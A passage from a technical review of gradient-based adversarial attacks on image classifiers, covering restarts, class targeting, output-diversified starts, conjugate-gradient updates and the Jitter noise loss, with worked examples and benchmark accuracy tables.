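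*Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) retests logit penalties using Auto-PGD with five restarts. It concludes that the penalties alone do not provide enough robustness against strong attacks, though they can help when combined with adversarial training.

Once a run explores well, restarts add little on most adversarially trained models. In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022) ran Auto-PGD on 64 models from a public benchmark. Going from one run to five raised the attack success rate by less than 0.4 percentage points on 63 of the models and by 0.9 on the other.

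### Attacking each class in turn

A random restart may climb back to the same wrong class. The attacker can prevent this by choosing a different target class for each run, as in the MultiTargeted attack from *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019).

For a linear model, running this method toward each wrong class finds a misclassified picture if there is one. This is because the gap z_c − z_y between a target class c and the true class is a weighted sum of pixels, and sign steps make that sum as large as the box allows. For the two-pixel cat, this takes only two runs, one toward dog and one toward frog.

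There is no such guarantee for deep networks, and the gain for the same number of gradients can be small. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, list Gowal and colleagues' results on Mądry and colleagues' models alongside the number of gradients used. With 180,000 gradients per image, MultiTargeted reduced the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 44.03%, and a carefully tuned PGD reduced it to 44.51%. On the MNIST model, PGD did slightly better, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.36% for MultiTargeted.

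Croce and Hein found a similar split between datasets when they compared two forms of Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. One used five random restarts, and the other made nine runs, each targeting one of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. Targeting gave lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet, but it did worse on six of nine MNIST models. Its advantage was usually one to four points, but it exceeded 11 points on three CIFAR-10 models. On one of those, robust accuracy was 48.41% with random restarts and 35.93% with targeting. Nine runs take 80% more computation than five, but this is unlikely to explain gaps that large on its own, because restarts usually add little.

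Another option is to change the loss partway through a run, so that the attack can leave a point that is a maximum of one loss but not the other. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested this with PGD, starting from the original picture instead of a random point. Compared with using a single loss, combining cross-entropy with CW lowered average robust accuracy by 1.05 points, and combining cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by 1.39 points. This wouldn't help in the two-pixel cat example, because the dog corner is a local maximum of all three losses.

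### Starting points with different outputs

Uniform random starts differ in their pixels but often hardly differ in their logits, because random changes to thousands of pixels largely cancel out. Tashiro and colleagues instead choose starting points whose logits differ. For each restart, they draw a random direction w, a list of one number between −1 and 1 for each class. They then move the picture to increase

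w · f(x) = Σ_i w_i z_i

where f(x) is the list of logits. The gradient of this sum is Σ_i w_i ∇z_i. It combines the same rows of the Jacobian as the loss gradient does, but with random weights in place of the softmax weights. After two sign steps, the ordinary attack takes over. The direction w stays the same for both steps, unlike noise that an attack redraws at every step.

For the two-pixel cat, suppose w is −0.5 for cat, −0.2 for dog and 0.8 for frog. The slope for pixel 1 is −0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −11, and the slope for pixel 2 is −7.4. Both slopes are negative, so a step of length ε darkens both pixels and lands on the frog corner. PGD ends at that corner whenever w darkens pixel 1, which happens in half of all draws, while uniform starts succeed only 35% of the time.

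Tashiro and colleagues measured diversity on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model as the average distance between the logits of two starting points. The distance was 0.38 for uniform starts and 6.41 for their starts. Using the two extra steps for ordinary PGD gave only 0.43, so the diversity came from the random direction rather than the extra steps.

The gain in attack success was much smaller. With 20 restarts and equal computation, the new starts lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model from 46.06% to 44.45%. An ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 43.5% to 42.3%, and an MNIST model's from 90.31% to 90.21%. Many of the new logits presumably don't lead to a successful attack. The saving in computation is more impressive, as the 44.45% result took 400 gradients per image and slightly beat the tuned PGD, which used 180,000.

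Better starts help most on models where plain PGD greatly overestimates robustness. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared several attacks, including AutoAttack (Croce and Hein's set of four attacks), on 35 CIFAR-10 models. On most models, accuracy under attack was less than 1.5 points lower with output-diversified starts than with uniform ones. The table shows accuracy under attack, in percent, for one typical model (RST) and three on which the gap was much larger.

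| Model | PGD, uniform starts | PGD, output-diversified starts | AutoAttack | Adaptive Auto Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RST | 60.64 | 59.44 | 59.53 | 59.42 |
| Feature Scatter | 54.63 | 42.91 | 36.62 | 36.31 |
| Interpolation | 66.72 | 49.35 | 36.45 | 36.21 |
| Regularization | 52.77 | 19.73 | 1.35 | 0.89 |

The PGD attacks in both columns use four restarts and about 100 steps per image, so the difference between them comes from the starting points. But the other two attacks, which use more computation, reduce accuracy much further on the last three models.

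### Learning which directions work

Liu and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Auto Attack, uses successful attacks to choose which directions to try next. The team first ran output-diversified attacks on 11 models and recorded the direction w behind each success. The successful values of w did not average to zero for every class, which showed that some directions worked better than others. This bias varied from model to model.

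On some models, the successful directions lowered the true class's logit and raised the logit of the class the attack ended in, as one would expect. On others, the attack did better by first raising the true class's logit. Liu and colleagues suspect gradient masking in these cases.

The attack uses random directions on its first run, then adds up the successful ones across all images and records the sign of the total for each class. On later runs, it draws the true class's weight between −0.5 and 0.1 if that class's sign is negative, or between −0.1 and 0.5 if it is positive. It gives one randomly chosen wrong class a weight of 0.8 or −0.8, matching that class's sign, and draws the remaining weights at random to keep the directions varied. Successes on easy images therefore guide the search on harder ones, which is a form of exploitation across images.

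Liu and colleagues compared the learned directions with random ones and with the learned ones reversed, using five runs of 30 steps for each. On eight of the 11 models, the learned directions beat random ones by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. On the Interpolation model, accuracy was 40.01% with learned directions, 42.52% with random ones and 55.47% with reversed ones, so a bad starting direction can weaken the attack by more than a learned one strengthens it.

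The attack also drops images that it seems unlikely to fool. Before each new run, it ranks the images by loss and drops those with the lowest. It drops none at first, then a further 10% each time until it reaches 90%. The remaining images get longer runs, but an image dropped too early counts as correctly classified.

With both changes, Adaptive Auto Attack found lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on every one of the nearly 50 models tested. The average difference was only 0.1 points, but Adaptive Auto Attack computed less than a fifth as many gradients.

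### Conjugate gradients

Exploration can also come from the update rule, without any random numbers. Yamamura and colleagues keep Auto-PGD's step sizes and checkpoints but replace its gradient and momentum with a direction s based on the conjugate gradient method, a standard technique for solving linear equations. Let d = ∇L(x_{t−1}) − ∇L(x_t) be the change in the gradient over the last step. Then

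β_t = −(∇L(x_t) · d) / (s_{t−1} · d)

s_t = ∇L(x_t) + β_t s_{t−1}

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + η · sign(s_t) )

The attack sets β to zero if the denominator in the formula for β is zero. A positive β adds a multiple of the previous direction to the new one, as momentum does. A negative β subtracts a multiple of it, which can take the attack out of a corner where the gradient alone would keep it.

On the two-pixel cat with cross-entropy, the first step leads to the dog corner as before. The gradient has changed from (0.88, −1.15) to (2.93, −1.00), which gives a β of −3.59 and a direction of (−0.22, 3.12). Both signs of the direction have flipped, so the attack crosses to the opposite corner, (0.40, 0.60). It stays there for one step and reaches the frog corner on the next. With the CW loss, the attack would never leave the dog corner, because the gradient is the same at both points, which makes β zero.

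Negative values of β seem essential. In tests on three models, Yamamura and colleagues replaced them with zero, which affected 30% to 41% of steps. On a model by Ding and colleagues, the attack's success rate fell from 55.77% to 50.68%, close to Auto-PGD's 49.67%. On the other two models, it fell slightly below Auto-PGD's.

With five restarts and the CW loss, the conjugate-gradient attack beat Auto-PGD on 63 of the 64 models, usually by less than a point. The largest gain was 6.1 points, on Ding and colleagues' model. On about three quarters of the models, a single run of the conjugate-gradient attack did at least as well as five runs of Auto-PGD.

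The conjugate-gradient attack did better because it reached different classes. On CIFAR-10, the nearest wrong class changed during the search for 42.47% of images, compared with 1.36% under Auto-PGD. For 96% of the images that only the conjugate-gradient attack broke, it targeted a different class from Auto-PGD. This supports the suspicion that CW attacks fail because they keep targeting whichever wrong class is nearest at the start.

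Yamamura and colleagues also define a Diversity Index to measure how widely a search spreads. They take the last ten points, link every pair closer than a distance θ, and compute how often two points linked to the same third point are also linked to each other. That fraction is the clustering coefficient C(θ), which is high if the points form tight groups. The index averages 1 − C(θ) over distances from zero to M, the largest distance possible within the box:

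DI = (1/M) ∫₀ᴹ (1 − C(θ)) dθ

Auto-PGD's index fell gradually during the run, which fits the intended move from exploration to exploitation. But it was low from the start because the projection kept returning the attack to nearly the same place. The conjugate-gradient attack had a higher index, especially while its steps were long.

A high index doesn't prove that the search is useful, since aimless jumping would also score well. Switching update rules during a run on Ding and colleagues' model gives better evidence. Using conjugate gradients until the step size was first halved, and ordinary gradients afterwards, gave the full success rate of 55.77%. The reverse order gave 50.85%, so nearly all the benefit came from exploring early.

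Yamamura and colleagues then compared five restarts of 100 steps with a single run of 500 steps. The success rates differed by less than 0.3 points on 63 of the 64 models and by 0.45 points on the other. They conclude that the attack's diversity comes from its update direction, not from random starting points. The single run also explores for longer, because its first checkpoint comes after 110 steps instead of 22. They did not make the same comparison for Auto-PGD, so the result may not carry over to attacks that return to the same corner.

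The advantage nearly disappears when other attacks already explore in different ways. Yamamura and colleagues put their conjugate-gradient attack into AutoAttack in place of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and tested the new set on eight models. The success rate changed by at most 0.05 percentage points on seven of them and rose by 0.32 points on the other. On Ding and colleagues' model, it rose only from 58.56% to 58.60%, because the targeted attacks had already found almost all the adversarial examples that the new attack could add.

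## What happens to the attack when noise is added to the model's output?

Restarts, longer steps and new target classes widen the search by changing how the attack moves. An attacker can instead add noise to the model's output before computing the loss. Schwinn and colleagues do this with a loss function called Jitter, which adds new random noise at every step. They argue that ordinary gradient attacks exploit the local slope and have no mechanism that encourages exploration.

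### The Jitter loss, part by part

Jitter begins by rescaling the logits. It divides them by the largest absolute value among them and multiplies them by a constant, usually 10:

ẑ = 10 · z / max_j |z_j|

Rescaling turns logits of (4, 2, 1) into (10, 5, 2.5). Multiplying the model's logits by a positive constant no longer changes the loss, so the same formula works for models with very large or very small logits. Adding a constant to every logit still changes this loss, but does not change the DLR loss. If we add 7 to each logit in the example, the predictions stay the same, but the probability of the top class after rescaling falls from 0.993 to 0.815.

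The softmax then turns the scaled logits into probabilities p, here 0.9928, 0.0067 and 0.0005. Jitter compares these with a list t that has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. Before any noise, the loss is the Euclidean distance between the two lists:

D = √( Σ_i (p_i − t_i)² )

D is 0 if the model is certain and right, and √2 if it is certain and wrong. In the example it is 0.0099.

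The next part is the noise. For each class, the attack draws a number n_i from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and adds it to that class's probability:

L = √( Σ_i (p_i + n_i − t_i)² )

Schwinn and colleagues choose σ separately for each model, trying 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 on 100 images.

Once the model misclassifies the picture, Jitter divides L by the size of the perturbation, so the attack can also raise the loss by shrinking the perturbation. The attack accepts a smaller perturbation only if the model still misclassifies the picture. The division therefore can't lower the success rate, and it doesn't affect the search for the first misclassified picture.

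In the journal version of their paper, *Exploring misclassifications of robust neural networks to enhance adversarial attacks* (2023), Schwinn and colleagues give two reasons for using a distance instead of an existing loss. Cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability, so noise on the other classes would have no effect. The CW and DLR losses use raw logits, whose range varies from picture to picture, so it is hard to choose a suitable σ.

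### One name, several attacks

The text of the original paper describes adding the noise to the logits, but its formula and code add it after the softmax. So does torchattacks, a public library of attacks for PyTorch. The difference matters a great deal because it affects the gradient.

The library's version also differs from the paper in using the squared distance, taking sign steps without momentum, and returning the last picture it reaches. Without the rule of accepting only successful changes, dividing by the perturbation size could lead a run back to a correctly classified picture.

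Two later papers describe the division differently again. Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, divide at every step after the first, whether or not the attack has succeeded, which favours small changes while large ones are still needed. Their formulas also apply σ twice, which would turn their stated noise of 0.1 into 0.01, though this may be a misprint. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, print the two cases in reverse, dividing while the model is still right, although their text says the opposite. Results reported for "Jitter" may therefore depend on which version was used.

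### How the noise reaches the pixels

The gradient depends on how each probability responds to each scaled logit. Raising class j's scaled logit raises p_j at a rate of p_j(1 − p_j) and lowers every other p_i at a rate of p_i p_j. The noise doesn't depend on the picture, so its gradient with respect to the picture is zero.

Applying the chain rule to L, and holding the rescaling factor fixed for now, gives a gradient that points in the direction

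Σ_j w_j ∇z_j

where ∇z_j is class j's row of the Jacobian and the weights are

w_j = p_j (d_j − d̄) + p_j (n_j − n̄)

Here d_j = p_j − t_j is the noise-free error for class j, d̄ = Σ_i p_i d_i is the average error weighted by the probabilities, and n̄ is the same weighted average of the noise. A positive factor in front of the sum changes only the gradient's length, which has no effect on sign steps.

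The first term in w_j is the signal, the weight class j would have without noise. The second is a random number for each class. Output noise is therefore a random direction over the classes, which the Jacobian turns into a change in the pixels. Tashiro and colleagues build their output-diversified starting points in almost the same way, but their direction is fixed and gives every class an equal chance of a large weight. In Jitter, the factor p_j makes the noise small for any class to which the model assigns a very low probability.

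If every row of the Jacobian is zero, the gradient is zero whatever the weights on those rows are. The loss still varies with each draw of noise, but not with the picture, so the noise gives the attack no direction to move in. In their journal version, Schwinn and colleagues motivate the noise partly by citing Neelakantan and colleagues, who added noise to a network's weight updates during training and reached a lower training loss. But unlike noise in the output, noise in the updates moves the search even on a flat surface.

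A saturated softmax has the same effect. If the computed probabilities are exactly 1, 0 and 0, then n̄ equals the noise on the true class and all three weights are zero. Noise alone can't fix this. In Jitter, the rescaling comes first and restores the gradient, which lets the noise have an effect.

Even a healthy Jacobian limits the directions the attack can search. The weights on its rows always add up to zero, so with ten classes, nine numbers determine the whole step. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so most of the directions in which it could change are out of reach from any given point. On a jagged surface, where the rows are misleading, reweighting them is unlikely to produce a good direction. With only two classes, the noise can reverse the step but can't produce a new direction.

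### Why cross-entropy ignores the noise

If we add noise after the softmax and use cross-entropy, the loss is −log(p_y + n_y) and its gradient is

−∇p_y / (p_y + n_y)

The gradient does not depend on the noise added to the wrong classes. The noise on the true class appears only in the denominator, where it changes the gradient's length, so a sign step stays the same.

The exception is when the noise makes p_y + n_y negative. The logarithm is then undefined, but the gradient formula still gives a value, with its direction reversed. With σ = 0.1, this happens in 16% of draws if p_y is 0.1, but it requires a draw five standard deviations below the mean if p_y is 0.5.

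Schwinn and colleagues found that noise did not improve their cross-entropy attack. They suggest that this is because the loss depends only on the true class's output, which explains why noise on the other classes did not help. The denominator explains why noise on the true class's output did not help either.

Noise added to the logits, before the softmax, would instead multiply each wrong class's weight in the cross-entropy gradient by exp(n_i), apart from a factor common to all of them. This can shift the emphasis from one wrong class to another, but every weight stays positive, so no term in the gradient steers the attack away from a wrong class. Noise of 0.1 would change each weight by only about 10%.

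The CW loss also works on logits. Schwinn and colleagues multiplied σ by the image's largest logit when they tested CW and DLR. Noise on the logits can change which wrong class counts as the nearest, but the true class keeps its weight of −1, so noisy CW amounts to choosing at random between wrong classes with similar logits. For logits of (4, 2, 1) and a σ of 0.1 before scaling, it would choose the third class instead of the second in about 4% of draws. Noisy DLR can also change how much weight the attack gives each class in the DLR formula.

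### The noise has no average effect

For the squared distance, the gradient is proportional to the weights above and depends on the noise only through them. The noise has a mean of zero, so averaging the gradient over many noise draws at the same picture recovers the noise-free gradient. The average squared loss is D² plus a constant, so it has the same maxima as D². Output noise therefore doesn't smooth the loss surface or remove local maxima.

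The gradient of the unsquared distance has an extra factor of 1/L, which depends on the noise but doesn't change the gradient's direction for any one draw. Averaged over many draws, the gradient is shorter than the noise-free gradient but points the same way, because normally distributed noise of equal size in every class is equally likely to point in any direction.

So any effect of the noise comes from individual draws. A single step can take the attack to a picture it would not have reached without noise, and the attack then follows a different gradient from there.

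### A worked example

This example again uses the logits (4, 2, 1), with the true class first, a scale of 10, and a noise draw of (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The table gives the weight on each class's row of the Jacobian.

| | True class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.9928 | 0.0067 | 0.0005 |
| Signal | −0.000097 | 0.000093 | 0.000004 |
| Noise | 0.001328 | −0.001329 | 0.000001 |
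| Sum | 0.001231 | −0.001236 | 0.000005 |

The signal lowers the true class's score and raises the second class's score. The noise is about 14 times as large and does the opposite, so this step makes the model more confident in the true class.

The third class has little effect because its probability is a twelfth of the second's, and the noise on it is correspondingly smaller. So for a picture the model classifies with high confidence, the random direction over the classes mostly points either toward the nearest wrong class or away from it.

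Now suppose the attack has reached a picture with probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, and draws the same noise.

| | True class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Signal | −0.218 | 0.186 | 0.032 |
| Noise | 0.036 | −0.048 | 0.012 |
| Sum | −0.182 | 0.138 | 0.044 |

The signal is now four to six times as large as the noise for the two leading classes, and the step lowers the true class's score as intended.

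We treated the rescaling factor as a constant here, but torchattacks also differentiates through it. If the true class has the largest logit in absolute value, its scaled logit is always 10, and only the other scaled logits can change. In the first table, differentiating through the factor changes the true class's signal to −0.000047 and its noise to 0.000664. The noise is still about 14 times the size of the signal.

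### Random when confident, directed near the boundary

The two tables follow a general rule. For the true class, the signal is −p_y D² and the noise has a standard deviation of p_y σ D, so the ratio of noise to signal is typically σ/D. Noise dominates when the noise-free loss D is smaller than σ, and it shrinks relative to the signal as D rises.

The next table shows how often the noise reverses the true class's weight, assuming that only one wrong class has any appreciable probability.

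| Probability of the true class | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 39% | 44% | 47% |
| 0.95 | 8% | 24% | 36% |
| 0.90 | 0.2% | 8% | 24% |
| 0.80 | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 8% |
| 0.50 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.02% |

The search is nearly random where the model is confident and becomes an ordinary directed search near the boundary between two classes. The attack makes this transition without a schedule like Auto-PGD's.

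This account is a derivation from the loss formula, not a published finding. It fits an observation by Schwinn and colleagues that the loss fluctuates much more during a Jitter attack than during a DLR attack. It is harder to reconcile with their observation that performance was stable across the scales they tried, between 2 and 20. For logits of (4, 2, 1) and a σ of 0.1, the noise is typically a fifth of the signal at a scale of 2, ten times the signal at 10, and over 1,500 times at 20. If the random phase were important, the scale should affect performance. Perhaps most pictures leave that phase within a few steps, or the phase contributes less than the derivation suggests.

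### The two-pixel cat with noise

The two-pixel cat example shows how a backward step can help. The model's logits for the original picture are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog. In this example, σ is 0.1, the step size is 0.06, and the gradient calculation also differentiates the rescaling factor.

Because the cat's scaled logit stays at 10, the attack can raise the dog's scaled logit only by raising the ratio of the dog logit to the cat logit. The slopes for this are 10 − ½ × 2 = 9 for the first pixel and 3 − ½ × 4 = 1 for the second. Both slopes are positive, so without noise Jitter brightens both pixels, continues toward dog, and ends at the same corner as PGD, where the model still classifies the image correctly.

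With noise, the first step goes backward in about 46% of runs, darkening both pixels and moving the picture to (0.44, 0.44), where frog is nearer than dog. In about 59% of these runs, the next step moves to the frog corner, where the model misclassifies the picture. So about 27% of all runs succeed within two steps. Another 19% return to the original picture and can try again.

In this case, the attack moved away from dog and happened to reach a point from which frog was closer. The noise did not select frog, because frog's probability after rescaling was below 0.0001 at the original picture and the noise on it therefore had almost no influence.

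Nearly half of the runs go toward dog for the first two steps, reaching (0.60, 0.50). Turning back from there would take a draw about four standard deviations from the mean. At the dog corner it would take five, or roughly one draw in eight million. The noise is weakest where this attack is stuck because the picture is close to a boundary, though that boundary is just outside the box. A larger σ would help the attack escape but would also make it more erratic near boundaries it could cross.

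### What a noisy loss does to Auto-PGD

Schwinn and colleagues run Jitter inside Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD, which compares loss values to choose its best picture and to decide whether to shorten its steps. If those values include the noise, a random change in the loss can count as progress.

With ten classes and a σ of 0.1, the noise alone gives a loss of about 0.31 at a picture that the model classifies with near certainty, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 between draws. Over the 22 steps before Auto-PGD's first checkpoint, the highest loss from noise alone would typically be about 0.44. For a picture's average noisy loss to match that, its noise-free loss must be about 0.31, which requires lowering the true class's probability to about 0.78. Until the attack finds such a picture, its "best" picture is largely a random choice from those it has visited.

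Noise can also shrink the step size. Auto-PGD keeps its step size only if at least 17 out of 22 steps raise the loss. When noise dominates, about half of them do, and the chance of reaching 17 is below one in a thousand. The attack would therefore halve its step size at almost every checkpoint for as long as the model stayed confident. Because Auto-PGD explores by taking long steps, noise that was meant to add exploration could shorten the period in which it explores.

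Dividing by the perturbation size causes another problem for these comparisons. On CIFAR-10, changing every pixel value by the full budget of 8/255 produces a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74. A misclassified picture with a loss of 0.75 would then score 0.43, below a correctly classified one with a loss of 0.70. An attack that returned only the highest-scoring picture could therefore discard a success. Storing every misclassified picture as soon as it appears prevents this.

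The attack can fix the noisy comparisons with little extra computation by taking the gradient from the noisy loss but using D to choose the best picture and the step size. D requires no extra pass through the network because the attack has already computed the probabilities.

Momentum reduces the noise more directly. A quarter of each Auto-PGD move comes from the previous move. If the noise in each new step is independent, and we ignore the projection, momentum reduces the noise's standard deviation by about 23%. An attack that gave the previous move a weight of 0.9 and the new step 0.1 would reduce it by 77%. Since the noise has no average effect, heavier momentum brings the attack closer to the noise-free one and removes most of the exploration.

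Keeping the same draw for several steps would have the opposite effect, because the steps can then add up, as they do in Tashiro and colleagues' starting points. With a new draw each time, a purely random search tends to retrace its path, so 100 short steps move a pixel only about ten step lengths from where it began, if the box is large enough. Keeping the draw constant matters less for Auto-PGD's first steps, which are long enough to cross the box in one step, than for plain PGD with the library's default step of 2/255.

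## Does output noise make attacks succeed more often?

Output noise makes attacks succeed slightly more often on most models. In tests that change only the noise, adding it typically lowers accuracy under attack by about half a percentage point, though on one model the drop is more than ten points. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the team that proposed Jitter.

### Jitter against other losses

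Schwinn and colleagues first tested Jitter on 19 CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks. They ran Auto-PGD for 100 steps with a budget of 8/255, using cross-entropy, CW, DLR or Jitter as the loss. Jitter gave the lowest accuracy on all 19 models. Its median lead over the next-best loss was about 0.5 points, and its largest was 13.8 points, on the Jin and Rinard model, which has very small logits.

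For the journal version, Schwinn and colleagues extended the comparison to 30 models: 21 on CIFAR-10, seven on CIFAR-100 and two on ImageNet, where the budget was 4/255. They also added two attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the model. Jitter's median lead over the best of its five rivals was 0.6 points. It had a higher success rate than its rivals on 29 models, although the abstract claims all 30. The difference on the remaining model hardly matters, because every attack except cross-entropy reduced its accuracy to 0.14% or less.

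So Jitter is a strong attack for the compute it uses. But it differs from the other losses in three ways that could affect its success: it rescales the logits, measures a distance between probabilities, and adds noise. We can't tell how much the noise contributed just from Jitter outperforming the other losses.

### Adding one component at a time

Schwinn and colleagues separated the three changes on only one model, Jin and Rinard's. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

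| Attack | Accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 52.34 | |
| With rescaled logits | 18.29 | 34.05 |
| With the distance loss | 18.13 | 0.16 |
| With noise | 7.54 | 10.59 |

Rescaling accounts for about three quarters of the total drop in accuracy, and noise for nearly all the rest. But the model classified only 18.13% of the images correctly before Schwinn and colleagues added the noise, and the noise made it misclassify more than half of those. The distance loss did almost nothing by itself, since its purpose is to let the noise have an effect.

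The journal version also tests the two older losses with noise on this model. Adding noise to DLR lowered accuracy from 21.22% to 7.61%, almost exactly Jitter's result. The rescaling and the distance loss are therefore not essential here, as long as the attack uses a loss that works with small logits.

Adding noise to CW lowered accuracy from 47.78% to 35.21%. This result is weaker but more informative about how noise helps. If we treat the size of the noise as fixed, noise can change the CW gradient only by changing which wrong class counts as the nearest. If that alone caused the 12.57-point drop, it would support the suspicion that CW fails on this model because it keeps moving toward a class it can't reach. But the noise also disturbs the loss values that Auto-PGD uses to set its step size and choose its best picture, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

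Jin and Rinard's model is a poor guide to other models, because ordinary attacks make it look around 50 points more robust than it is. We need to know how noise affects attacks on models whose gradients already guide those attacks fairly well.

### Noise alone on 28 models

The best evidence is in an appendix to the journal version, where Schwinn and colleagues report results for CW and DLR with and without noise on all 28 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models. The table shows percentage accuracy under attack for six of the CIFAR-10 models.

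| Model | CW | CW with noise | DLR | DLR with noise | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Rinard | 47.78 | 35.21 | 21.22 | 7.61 | 7.60 |
| Ding and colleagues | 51.07 | 48.38 | 51.29 | 47.34 | 47.88 |
| Wong and colleagues | 45.95 | 44.26 | 47.05 | 45.70 | 44.54 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 56.44 | 55.33 | 57.23 | 55.87 | 55.94 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 60.61 | 60.52 | 60.88 | 60.41 | 60.12 |
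| Wu and colleagues | 56.76 | 56.48 | 56.82 | 57.01 | 56.59 |

Noise raised the CW attack's success rate on all 28 models, with a median gain of 0.56 points. It raised the DLR attack's success rate on 25 models, with a median gain of 0.50 points. On the other three, including Wu and colleagues' model, it lowered DLR's success rate by at most 0.19 points, contrary to the paper's statement that noise never reduced the success rate. The gain exceeded one point on six models with CW and on ten with DLR.

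The average benefit looks real, although the figure for any one model is uncertain because the gains are small, Auto-PGD starts from a random point, and the paper gives no results for repeated runs. Two of its tables give a rough idea of how much runs vary. They list Jitter's accuracy on the same 21 CIFAR-10 models with the same number of steps, and the figures differ by up to 0.15 points, presumably because they come from different runs. For CW, 25 of the 28 gains are larger than that, as are 21 of the gains for DLR. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for a loss that improved on every model.

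Schwinn and colleagues tuned the noise strength for each model, which raises another doubt. They kept the value of σ that did best on 100 images. Zero was an option, so the tuning could turn the noise off for any model where it hurt the attack. The Jitter results therefore don't show the effect of noise at a fixed strength. The published tables don't list the chosen values, so some of those results may have used no noise. The paper doesn't say whether they tuned noisy CW and DLR the same way.

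This tuning probably didn't inflate the results much. A gain of half a percentage point is half an image in a sample of 100, so on a typical model the choice between settings must have been close to arbitrary. Those 100 images are also at most 1% of the CIFAR-10 test set, so unusually good results on them would have little effect on the overall success rate. Schwinn and colleagues also report similar success rates for σ values from 0.05 to 0.2, while values above 0.25 did worse on average than no noise.

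In the same appendix, accuracy on the 20 CIFAR-10 models other than Jin and Rinard's was on average 0.79 points lower under Jitter than under CW. Adding noise to CW cut the gap to 0.08 points, so noise alone can produce about nine tenths of Jitter's advantage over CW. Either CW or DLR with noise did better than Jitter on 10 of the 21 CIFAR-10 models, though on three of them by only 0.01 points.

On the seven CIFAR-100 models, noise narrowed the gap between CW and Jitter by only about half, from 0.97 to 0.52 points, and Jitter stayed ahead on all seven. Either the rescaling or the distance loss must help more when there are 100 classes. It is unclear which, because the only step-by-step test used a CIFAR-10 model.

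### Can more computation replace the noise?

An attacker who wants a wider search could instead use more steps and restarts. Schwinn and colleagues gave DLR and Jitter ten times the original budget, with five restarts of 200 steps each. A single 100-step run of Jitter still beat DLR with the larger budget on all 21 CIFAR-10 models.

This suggests that noise finds images that random restarts miss, but DLR was a weak baseline on these models. A single 100-step run of CW, with no noise, also beat the larger DLR attack on 11 of the 21 models. Schwinn and colleagues had good reason to choose DLR, since Croce and Hein had found it the most reliable of their four attacks. In Croce and Hein's tests, DLR was always within 12 points of the best attack, whereas cross-entropy trailed by up to 89. But a cleaner test of the noise would give the larger budget to Jitter with σ set to zero.

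The next table shows accuracy under attack, in percent, for the two models that gained most from the larger budget and one that gained little.

| Model | DLR, 1 run of 100 steps | DLR, 5 runs of 200 | Jitter, 1 run of 100 | Jitter, 5 runs of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Rinard | 21.33 | 12.43 | 7.54 | 1.03 |
| Ding and colleagues | 51.29 | 50.19 | 47.85 | 43.62 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 60.88 | 60.62 | 60.08 | 59.90 |

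Across the 21 models, extra computation helped Jitter only slightly more than DLR, with median gains of 0.34 and 0.26 points. The difference was much larger on Ding and colleagues' model, where Jitter gained 4.2 points and DLR gained 1.1. We would expect such a difference if noise leads the runs to different places, so that each new run has a fresh chance of success.

On many models, a wider search may find few additional adversarial examples. The strongest attack in Liu and colleagues' comparison left Carmon and colleagues' model, listed there as RST, with 59.42% accuracy. A single Jitter run already came within 0.7 points of that, so a wider search can't gain much on a model like this.

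### Against attacks on every class

Schwinn and colleagues wanted noise to spread the attack over more wrong classes. An attacker can do this directly by targeting each class in turn, but their comparison does not include such an attack. They note that targeting each class usually works better than a single untargeted attack, but object that it takes too much computation when there are many classes. That objection is fair for ImageNet, but CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes per image, so nine runs would have covered them all.

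Results from other papers can partly fill the gap. AutoAttack, which includes targeted attacks, reduced the accuracy of Ding and colleagues' model to 41.44% in tests by Yamamura and colleagues. The larger Jitter attack reduced it to 43.62%, so AutoAttack succeeded where Jitter failed on at least two in every hundred test images.

The conjugate-gradient attack by Yamamura and colleagues, which uses no random numbers in its updates, did almost as well as Jitter on the same model. It left the model with an accuracy of 44.23% after 500 steps, compared with 50.33% for Auto-PGD. Jitter reached 43.62% but took 1,000 steps. Noise helped the older losses more on this model than on any other except Jin and Rinard's, and conjugate gradients also gained most over Auto-PGD on this model. Jitter and conjugate gradients may be solving the same problem, since Yamamura and colleagues found that their attack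 succeeded by moving to different wrong classes.

Jitter compares better on Jin and Rinard's model, which appears to be the one Liu and colleagues list as "Regularization". AutoAttack left that model with 1.35% accuracy, the larger Jitter attack with 1.03%, and Adaptive Auto Attack with 0.89%. Jitter used a single loss with noise and did about as well as sets of attacks designed so that one can succeed where another fails.

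### Does noise widen the search?

Schwinn and colleagues also measured how widely the attacks explored, because a higher success rate doesn't prove that an attack explored more. They had noticed that attacks with DLR mostly swap similar classes, such as cats with dogs, cars with trucks, and planes with ships. For each attack, they counted the different pairs of true class and wrong class that it produced.

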